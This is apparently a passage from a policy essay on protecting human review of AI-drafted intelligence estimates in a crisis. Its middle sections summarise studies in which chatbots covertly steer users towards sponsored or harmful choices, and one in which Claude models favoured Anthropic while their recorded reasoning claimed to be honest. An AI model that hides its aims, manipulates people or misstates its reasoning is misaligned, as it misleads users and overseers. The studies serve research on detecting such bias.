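Here, unlike in the catch-rate model, reviewers find nothing in the first five hours. But they can start checking for a lean before a crisis. An agency that reread the evidence behind one routine paper a week would review the 36 papers needed to detect a lean of 5 points in about eight months. It would have to keep using the same version of the software, since an update might change the lean.

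### Three reviewers and one summary

Several reviewers catch more flaws than one reviewer does because they miss different flaws. Suppose each of three reviewers misses half of all flaws. If each examines the raw evidence independently, a flaw gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent of the time.

Now suppose all three reviewers read the same AI summary, and the flaw lies in something it leaves out, such as the linguist's note that "fuel" meant heating oil. All three will probably ask about the omission if the summary hints at it, and otherwise none of them will. Together they miss close to half of such flaws, about as many as one reviewer would alone, and even ten reviewers would do little better.

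Most real cases lie between fully independent and fully correlated reviewers. Let *c* be the share of flaws on which the reviewers succeed or fail together. The group then misses 50c + 12.5(1 − c) percent of flaws, which is 31 percent when *c* is 0.5 and 46 percent when *c* is 0.9.

Haste makes this worse in two ways. Each reviewer misses more flaws, and reviewers are more likely to miss the same ones, because with three hours instead of three days they read the summary rather than the cables. Suppose haste raises each reviewer's miss rate to 70 percent, about the rate at which physicians missed omissions when they had no source document. Three hurried reviewers who still worked separately would together miss 34 percent of flaws. If they all relied on the same summary, so that *c* is 0.9, they would miss 66 percent. In this example, sharing the summary increases the share of missed flaws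 more than the higher individual miss rate does.

### Agencies that share one model

A president will usually treat agreement among three agencies as stronger evidence than one agency's opinion, but the three signatures don't show whether the agencies reached their views separately. Suppose an attack by Country X is as likely as not before anyone reports, and each agency is right 70 percent of the time. If three agencies separately warn of an attack, the odds of one are 7³ to 3³, or 343 to 27. This is a probability of 93 percent, which intelligence estimates call "very likely". If all three took their view from the same model's summary, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one opinion, and the probability is 70 percent, or "likely".

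*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the general worry about shared models to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan on *algorithmic monoculture*, the use of one model by many institutions. The model's errors then recur in all of them, and they lose the benefit of having several decision makers. U.S. agencies are partly in this position. They reportedly share the Osiris platform for open sources, but they still have their own secret sources and specialists. The risk is greatest when a crisis leaves analysts no time to consult anything but the shared summary.

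Buying models from different companies makes their errors only partly independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

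Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had judged applicants independently, only 0.3 percent (0.75 to the 20th power) would have been shut out. Similarly, if agencies' models tend to undervalue the same warning, it could fail to reach the top of any agency's pile. But multiple-choice tests and résumés are only rough stand-ins for intelligence work, where agencies also give their models different evidence.

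### Pfaff on how AI frames the question

Debora Pfaff, a research professor at the National Intelligence University, argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (*Studies in Intelligence*, June 2026) that AI starts influencing analysts before there is a draft to review. It affects how they frame a problem and which options they consider. A human colleague can do this too, but software can keep influencing their reasoning with "consistency, memory, and scale".

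In the Country X case, the software might suggest the question "When will Country X attack?", rank the intercepts by how well they answer it, and then write the draft. A reviewer would find that the question, the evidence and the draft agree, because the same bias had shaped all three. The State Department analyst was able to object to that question in the terms of reference only because someone had shown it to her and she had time to think about it.

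Pfaff also expects AI to narrow the range of views by steering analysts towards the most common interpretations, although professional standards encourage dissent. She warns that analysts under time pressure or a heavy workload may accept AI-generated content uncritically. They then judge a machine's interpretation of the evidence instead of forming their own. Junior analysts may also have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them judgment. If she is right, fewer reviewers in ten years will be able to produce the independent reading that reveals a lean in the AI's analysis.

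Her article is a short research note that draws on theories of cognition and reports no measurements. She overstates some points, such as her assertion that AI cannot think, citing as support that a chatbot, if asked, will explain that it can't generate new knowledge. Her warning about time pressure is better supported, since hurried pathologists gave an AI's estimates somewhat more weight. Her warning about narrowing is also better supported, since different models often make the same mistakes.

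### Experiments with hidden aims

Researchers have given an AI assistant a hidden aim to test whether people notice it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The search engine listed sponsored books near the top, and 22.4 percent of its users chose one, compared with 61.2 percent of people using a chatbot instructed to promote them.

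Only 22.3 percent of the people who used the promoting chatbot reported noticing any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. The hard part was becoming suspicious, since a reader who wanted a thriller was recommended a thriller. The researchers could detect the steering because they had data on hundreds of choices and knew that about 20 percent would be sponsored by chance. Individual readers had neither piece of information.

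When the researchers told people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5 percent still chose one, a drop too small to be statistically significant. Perhaps some of them didn't mind, since a promoted novel can still be good. When the researchers instead told the chatbot to hide its aim, fewer people noticed (14.6 percent), but fewer also chose a sponsored book (40.7 percent). That share was still well above the search engine's.

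Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems about money or personal relationships, each with one good option and three harmful ones. On the personal problems, people moved towards a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases after talking to an assistant with a hidden aim, compared with 12.8 percent after talking to a neutral one. On the money problems the rates were 61.4 and 28.3 percent, although the abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8. More than 86 percent of people who talked to the assistant with the hidden aim found it helpful. On the money problems, 13.2 percent of them mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

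The largest of these studies comes closest to policy analysis. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to an AI model with a covert goal, such as winning support for a government policy, while a comparison group read cards that favoured one side. On public policy, the people who talked to the model changed their beliefs more often than the card readers, and more of them agreed to sign a petition. The model was also more effective than the cards on investment choices, but on health its advantage was small and in one comparison it did worse.

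In one version of the experiment, Akbulut and colleagues told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. In another, they gave it the goal without suggesting tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. The second set of instructions was about as effective as the first on public policy. Reviewers who check each fact in a draft or look for loaded language could therefore find little wrong with an analysis that still sways its readers.

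These participants were members of the public with nothing at stake beyond a small bonus or an e-book. They had one conversation and no colleagues or raw sources to consult. Trained analysts would probably do better, as the West Point cadets did with aircraft. The three studies show that people often miss a hidden aim, but none varied how long people had to decide, so they don't show whether extra hours would have helped.

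### Rerunning the software

Bias is easier to test for in an AI system than in a human analyst, because an agency can record exactly what the system received and wrote, then run it again with one detail changed. The CIA's analysts in 2002 could not have judged the aluminium tubes afresh, with Iraq's name removed and no memory of the dispute.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, used this method on commercial models. In one test, a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked for the chance that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years. The researchers changed only the company's name and collected many answers for each version. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The company's prospects are arguably relevant to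 the question, but two recent Claude models showed the same lean in a second test, which mentioned the company only in passing and asked whether *any* company would succeed.

In a more artificial test, models estimated quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and the user said a good cause would get a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. An unaffected model's estimates would fall on that side half the time. By the researchers' measure of bias, two versions of Claude and one of Gemini were the most affected, with about 90 percent of their estimates on that side, compared with about 58 percent for GPT-5.6.

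Betley and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether any particular answer was biased, because the bias shows only in the distribution. A president's staff with only one estimate would have the same problem. Reading the software's recorded reasoning is not enough either. Claude models' reasoning often stated that the estimate was honest even when the overall pattern showed a bias, while Qwen models' reasoning often openly mentioned taking the donation into account. The log is more useful as a record of inputs that lets a reviewer repeat the test than as a trustworthy explanation of the estimate.

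Such a test needs many runs. Suppose a reviewer gives the drafting tool the same evidence under two country names, and the tool answers "attack likely" in 60 percent of runs for one and 40 percent for the other. If the name made no difference and the true rate was 50 percent for both, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about half the time with ten runs per name, and less than once in a hundred times with 100 runs per name. The extra runs take computing time, not the reviewer's time. A reviewer with under five hours, which is not enough to reread the evidence behind one paper, could probably still do this test if her agency had prepared it beforehand.

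The biases that Betley and colleagues found were often small, and the researchers didn't test high-stakes work. They also knew which detail to change, whereas a bias in an intelligence estimate might concern something that nobody thinks to vary. Changing a country's name can also change the right answer, because countries have different histories. Different companies' models leaned differently on the investment question but often in the same direction on the donations, so a second model could expose some biases and share others.

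If the reviewer swaps the names and gets 60 percent both times, she has learned that the tool doesn't single out Country X. It might still overstate the danger from every adversary. She can find that out only by checking the raw evidence or comparing old forecasts with what happened.

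## Ways to protect review in a crisis

Comparing old forecasts with what happened takes months, so an agency has to start it before a crisis. Other parts of review can also start early, and rules can protect some of the parts that can't. US intelligence agencies had such rules in the 1980s.

### The fast-track rules of 1981

In July 1981 the Director of Central Intelligence approved new procedures for joint estimates, which he wanted shorter and finished sooner. For urgent events and narrow questions, the agencies would write *special estimates* on a fast track with a time limit for each stage. In 1987 Hutchinson, then vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, sent these rules to the council's officers for revision (*Revision of 1981 Guidelines*, 1987).

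| | Most urgent special estimates | Other special estimates | Regular estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 2 days | 5 days | up to a month |
| Agency heads' final review | 1 day | 3 days | at least 7 working days |
| Whole process | 1 week | 3 weeks | 3 to 4 months |
| Length | 5 pages | 10 pages | 10 pages of key judgments, with the full text in a second volume |

For the most urgent papers, the agencies also had a day to settle the terms of reference and two days for coordination, by telephone if they couldn't meet. So 3 of about 6 days were for review, a slightly larger share than the 8 of 19 days in 2002.

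The 1981 rules saved time mainly by limiting the work. Each agency sent one officer who could speak for its head, and the agency heads had to release drafters from their other duties. The page limits probably mattered most. The 2002 Iraq estimate took about as long as the slower kind of special estimate, but it was 92 pages long, while the rules allowed ten pages plus essential annexes. Analysts had two days to read the Iraq draft, which would have been enough time to read ten pages several times.

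The NIC's chairman could shorten the schedule further if every agency had a chance to dissent and the director approved the final text. Neither condition covered the source check or red-teaming, although drafters were supposed to indicate how sound the supporting intelligence was.

By June 1987 the agencies broadly agreed that they needed more time for review. The Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to "slow down the interagency process", and the Navy wanted to drop fixed production timelines. The NSA's director complained that he received the terms of reference too late to review them, although that was the stage for arguing about the issues. A draft revision in July gave agencies five working days to review the final text of a special estimate and ten for a regular one. It exempted "the most time-sensitive estimates" from the five-day rule, so the estimates with the shortest schedules had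 no fixed minimum review time.

The complaints show that reviewers felt rushed, but not that fast-track estimates were wrong more often. Agencies usually ask for more time with a text when they want more influence over it.

### What the rules require of AI-written intelligence

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued the first detailed US rules on AI in national security, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It barred agencies from circulating reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without a warning that made this clear to readers. It also classed producing finished intelligence solely with AI as "high impact". An agency that wanted to do this had to test the system in realistic conditions, train its users, work to reduce automation bias and, where practicable, get an evaluation from people who had not developed the system.

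These rules applied to a narrow set of cases. An analyst who rewrote one paragraph of a machine draft could argue that the report no longer rested solely on AI. The framework set no minimum time for human review. Its strictest rule on presidential decisions barred agencies from removing the human from actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. It had no equivalent rule for intelligence used to decide whether to fight a conventional war.

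In January 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive for all the intelligence agencies. Agencies must tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it. Staff must be able to challenge and reject the software's findings, and they remain responsible for any analysis that uses those findings.

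President Trump replaced the Biden policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the 2024 memorandum behind the Biden framework "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. The U.S. Intelligence Community's public ethics page, *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, still listed the Biden framework in July, but the page may have been out of date. The framework was still formally in force in April, when the CIA announced its first AI-generated report, so the CIA had to warn readers if software alone wrote that report.

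The status of the ODNI directive is less clear. Its risk rules incorporate the framework, but its authority also rests on statutes, and the new memorandum doesn't name it. Trump's officials had earlier removed only the directive's references to diversity policy. Its requirement to tell readers about AI may therefore still apply. A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, requires the DNI to keep the agencies' AI rules up to date, whoever is president.

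The June memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use, but it has no rule on AI-written intelligence. It ordered officials to issue a replacement policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September, and to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. It isn't clear whether they met that deadline. Civilian rules are unlikely to require warning labels on intelligence reports, so the new policy may not require them either unless someone deliberately adds that rule.

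Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from cautious governance to fast adoption, and the privacy group EPIC titled its account *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) instead finds a more cautious stance in the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week. Klare has a point about the testing of AI models, but for readers of intelligence, the memorandum removed a specific protection and promised a policy whose contents are unknown.

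Allied rules are more general. NATO's 2021 principles for AI in defence include accountability, traceability and reliability, and Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI in 2024. Neither sets how long people must review an intelligence judgment. Allied intelligence services may have stricter rules that they keep secret.

Officials also don't always follow such guidance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which choose targets or process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The principles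 are in a memo, which has less force than a formal instruction, and the office that teaches them had filled three of its ten positions. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers.

### Estimates written before the crisis

The Senate committee concluded that the agencies should have started an estimate on Iraq before senators asked for one (Conclusion 88), which suggests keeping finished estimates ready for the most likely crises. The 1981 rules already provided for "contingency" estimates of what would happen if the United States took a certain step. According to Senator Mark Warner (2026), the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 includes a related provision, a task force to identify warning signs of Chinese military aggression over Taiwan.

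AI could reduce the work of keeping such estimates current. Suppose the estimate on Country X contains 20 judgments, and a reviewer needs six hours to check the evidence for each one. Reviewing the whole estimate takes 120 hours of work. If software compares each day's reports with the estimate and finds that the tanker trucks affect four judgments, reviewing those four takes 24 hours of work, which three people could finish in a day.

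A standing estimate helps with all three kinds of deadline because it is written and reviewed before anyone sets the deadline. It helps most when a leader sets the date, because the leader can read it while still undecided.

A standing estimate can preserve an old mistake, as the papers behind the 2002 estimate did. Software that sorts new evidence under existing judgments would make this worse if it filed a surprising report as a minor detail or didn't flag it at all. To reduce this risk, a new team could write a new estimate each year from the raw evidence, without seeing the old text. That would take analysts away from other work, and agencies complained in 1987 that they were already writing too many estimates. The next crisis may also come in a country that no standing estimate covers.

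### A minimum review period

Agencies could set a minimum period, say three working days, between completing a draft and delivering it, and allow only the DNI to waive it, in writing. No prominent official appears to have proposed exactly this, but the 2024 White House framework had a similar waiver for its safeguards on high-impact AI. Only an agency's chief AI officer could grant one, and could not delegate that power. The officer had to give written reasons, inform the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days, and review the waiver every year. The DNI also had to publish the number of waivers each year.

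A waiver rule would make somebody responsible for a rushed schedule. In 2002 nobody could show who had set the 1 October deadline. Under such a rule, the DNI would have had to sign a waiver for the weeks cut from the schedule, and a manager facing an impatient White House aide could have said that he lacked the authority to go faster.

Three working days don't guarantee much reading time. A reviewer who can spare three hours a day has nine hours, and in the earlier catch-rate model she would find 31 percent of findable errors. If her agency released her from other duties, as the 1981 rules required for drafters, she would have 24 hours and find 63 percent without changing the delivery date.

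The review period works best when the deadline is political, such as a vote, because everyone knows the date. When an adversary sets the deadline, the DNI may have to grant a waiver, and when a leader sets it, the president can order one. Frequent waivers would soon become a formality. A president could also avoid the rule by phoning the CIA director for an opinion, because a spoken opinion isn't an estimate. The rule would have to cover any written judgment that the agencies present as their joint view.

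### Dissents that travel with the first draft

On the day the first draft goes out, each agency could return a short note with its own probability and its main reason. Anyone who later saw the draft would also see the notes. If an aide took it to the president on day 2, the president would learn that five agencies put the chance of an attack at 80 percent and the best-informed one put it at 20 percent. The agencies would then test these positions during coordination and could change them.

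This takes each agency an hour or two, so it is possible under almost any deadline. It follows the 1981 principle that haste does not remove the right to dissent, but moves the dissent from the end of the process to the beginning.

But first reactions are often wrong, and an agency that has written down a number may defend it out of pride. A president who wants a war, or wants to avoid one, can also choose the note that supports that goal. Leaders can do this with finished estimates too, but a finished dissent comes with evidence and a reply from the majority.

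Dissents also need protection from late editing. In 1987 the State Department's intelligence bureau proposed that any final draft the director changed should go back to the agencies' representatives for review and comment. A rule that also covered formatting changes might have helped the bureau notice in 2002 that its uranium dissent was in the wrong place, especially if software had marked every sentence that moved.

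### A label that lists the checks

Existing labels show whether a machine took part, but they don't show a president whether a person has checked the result. NGA's border marks images, and the ODNI directive applies more broadly. Federal News Network also reported on an ODNI standard from December 2024 for how analysts cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

A four-line label on the first page could show which checks were done. For Country X, it might read: "Source check complete. Coordinated with four of six agencies. No red team. Agency heads have not approved." A fifth line could give the hours reviewers spent. Someone independent of the drafters should sign the label. The obvious choice is the official who already examines finished products for the DNI under the 2004 intelligence reform law, which the Belfer Center (2024) credits with formalizing the agencies'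 analytic standards. Congress would have to make clear that signing the label doesn't count as producing intelligence, which that official is barred from doing.

The label takes minutes to add, so there is time for it even when an adversary sets the deadline. It would be most useful to a leader who can move his own deadline, because he could see from "no red team" what review another day would allow. It would also help prevent the kind of confusion that arose in 2026, when people disagreed about whether software or an analyst had written the CIA's report.

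Readers may ignore a label that lists the review steps completed and skipped, as many people ignored the "Sponsored" mark when a chatbot recommended e-books. Managers may also treat each line as a box to tick. A twenty-minute red team meeting would be enough to change "no red team" to "red team complete", so the label should also give the hours spent. Some vagueness is legitimate, because a line about the source check could reveal to many readers that the case depends on one informant.

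### A second AI with the original sources

An agency could ask a different company's model to red-team the draft. The model would first read the original cables, transcripts and images without the draft and write its own judgment. Then it would compare the two, list the evidence the draft left out, and build the best case that Country X had staged the evidence. It could do this in an hour, so even a one-day schedule could include it. In the Country X example, it might find the linguist's note that "fuel" meant heating oil.

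The June White House memorandum would help supply the models, since it tells agencies to quickly adopt the most advanced ones from several vendors. But the choice of vendors depends on politics as well as quality. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, alleging illegal retaliation. Losing a leading developer leaves agencies with fewer independent models to choose from. Kim and colleagues also found that even models from different companies often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions.

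A harder problem is that giving a model access to secret sources can restrict who may read its output. Under the ODNI directive, if software might reveal the secret material it has read, its output normally takes the highest classification of anything it has read. If a model had read the CIA's closely held cables on Curveball, most of the estimate's coordinators could not have read its objections. Staff can lower the classification where the rules allow, but someone with access to the cables has to do this during the crisis. If the agency withholds such cables from the model, the model will miss what the human reviewers missed.

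Reviewers can also receive more objections than they have time to check. If the software raises 40 objections and each takes 20 minutes to check, the reviewer needs more than 13 hours, but a three-day schedule gives her only nine. Limiting the software to its ten most important objections would make the work manageable, but the software would then determine which objections she sees. She should write down her own probability estimate before reading the AI-written analysis or the objections to it, since hurried people tend to stay near the first answer they saw.

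### Reversible first moves

A government can protect review by taking a first step that it can undo. Kennedy's 1962 quarantine of Cuba let him act within days and postpone the air strike. Country X's neighbour might move its aircraft to several airfields, put air defences on alert or evacuate a border town while its agencies check the intelligence.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can change the decision. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the warning is false, and a needless war does 1,000 units of harm. If the neighbour strikes at once, the expected harm from a needless war is 300 units. If it spends three days on review, it finds a third of the false warnings, which lowers that harm to 200. But if the warning is true, there is a 20 percent chance that Country X attacks during those days, which also does 1,000 units of harm. That adds 0.7 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 140 units,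 so the expected harm from waiting is 340 units, compared with 300 from striking at once, and striking at once looks better.

If dispersing the aircraft halves the damage from an attack, the risk of waiting falls to 70 units and the total to 270, so the neighbour should wait for the review.

This approach suits an adversary's deadline because the first move reduces the damage if time runs out. It also suits a leader's deadline because the president has something to announce on television that night. But the other side may see dispersed aircraft as preparation for an attack. If the move raised the chance of an attack in those three days from 20 to 35 percent, the expected loss from waiting would be about 323 units, and striking at once would again look better. A step that a government can undo in theory may also be hard to undo in practice. Ships and troops can't stay on alert for months,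 and a leader who has sent them may feel that bringing them home would look like retreat.

### Contacts between rivals

Direct contact can reduce the fear that makes a government act before its agencies have finished their review. In the two-country game, the neighbour should wait if it thinks Country X is more likely than not to wait. If Country X's generals call to explain the annual fuelling exercise and invite an observer, the neighbour's estimate of that probability could rise from 40 to 60 percent. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963 because messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis. In 1988 they agreed to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles.

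In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could help in a crisis like the one in Chivvis and Kavanagh's Taiwan workshop. If a fake video showed Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, or an AI system appeared to have acted without orders, each government could ask the other what had happened. American analysts would still have to check the answer, but they would get it sooner.

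An AI-incident channel does not necessarily cover ordinary military movements, which are a more likely cause of a crisis. A rival can also lie, and a government planning a surprise attack has good reason to send reassuring messages. Most importantly, the other side has to answer. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Such contacts can remove the reason to hurry when an adversary seems to be setting the deadline, but they do little when the deadline is a vote in Congress or a date that a president has chosen for his own reasons.

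### An estimate before a vote on force

Congress could refuse to vote on a war until it has an up-to-date estimate. It has required estimates by law before, including one on Iran in the defence authorization act for 2007. Presidents don't welcome such requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes a House bill for fiscal 2008 that would have required an estimate on climate change. The Bush administration called it a "harmful precedent" that would reduce the agencies' flexibility, and House and Senate negotiators removed the requirement.

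War powers law doesn't address human review of intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*, the 1973 act requires the president to report to Congress when he sends forces into hostilities. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2009 proposal that a congressional committee considered, would have required him to consult a new body. A more recent bill, the U.S. Congress' *War Powers Reform Resolution*, would speed up votes on an authorization of force only if the authorization states an objective, the enemy, the countries involved and an end date within two years. The list doesn't include an intelligence estimate, although adding one would be a small change.

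If Congress required an intelligence analysis before voting to authorize force, the date of the vote would depend on when the analysis was finished. Senators who wanted to vote in October would have to request the analysis in the summer. The requirement would need an emergency exception, which could resemble a bill before the U.S. Congress in the late 1990s. That bill would have let the president use force against a grave foreign threat when Congress didn't have enough time to consider authorizing it. A president could still claim such an emergency when none existed, or attack without asking for a vote at all.

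An estimate can also mislead the people who wait for it. In late 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service, intelligence assessments concluded that a war to expel Iraq from Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators, including the chairmen of the intelligence and armed services committees, voted against the war largely because of these assessments. The ground war took days, and relatively few Americans died. A former staff member explained that the intelligence committee had never received information about US forces, such as the plan to use stealth aircraft. Estimates concern foreign countries, so even a careful one could have omitted this information. Congress would also have needed a comparison of both sides' forces from the Pentagon.

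### When delay costs lives

If the threat is real, each hour of review gives an enemy time to move its missiles, kill people who could have escaped or gain the advantage of striking first. Pentagon policy on drone defences requires the officials who approve them to treat delay as an operational risk and to give written reasons when they refuse a request, according to the department's statement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Requests that wait more than 30 days go to the defense secretary's office. A minimum review period would instead require written reasons for going faster.

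The Pentagon's rule makes sense for a drone over an airbase because a commander can test the equipment in advance and a wrong approval does limited damage. The memo also speeds approval by relying on earlier tests and on temporary or conditional permission. Standing estimates and reversible first moves apply the same ideas to a decision on war.

The objection is strongest against the minimum period, which adds delay by design. The waiver resolves it only if the DNI can judge quickly whether the adversary's deadline is real, and that judgment may rest on a hurried draft. Standing estimates avoid most of this delay because people do the work in advance. Early dissents, a label and a second AI add hours at most. Reversible moves resolve the objection directly when they protect the people whom delay would put at risk, but some targets appear only once. When the CIA learned where Iran's supreme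 leader would be on a Saturday morning in February 2026, no reversible step would have kept him there.

Review can also help a government act sooner. In 1973 Israel's military intelligence firmly believed that Egypt would not attack, and it rated war unlikely until the morning Egypt and Syria invaded. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. A serious challenge to that belief a week earlier might have led the government to call up its reserves in time.
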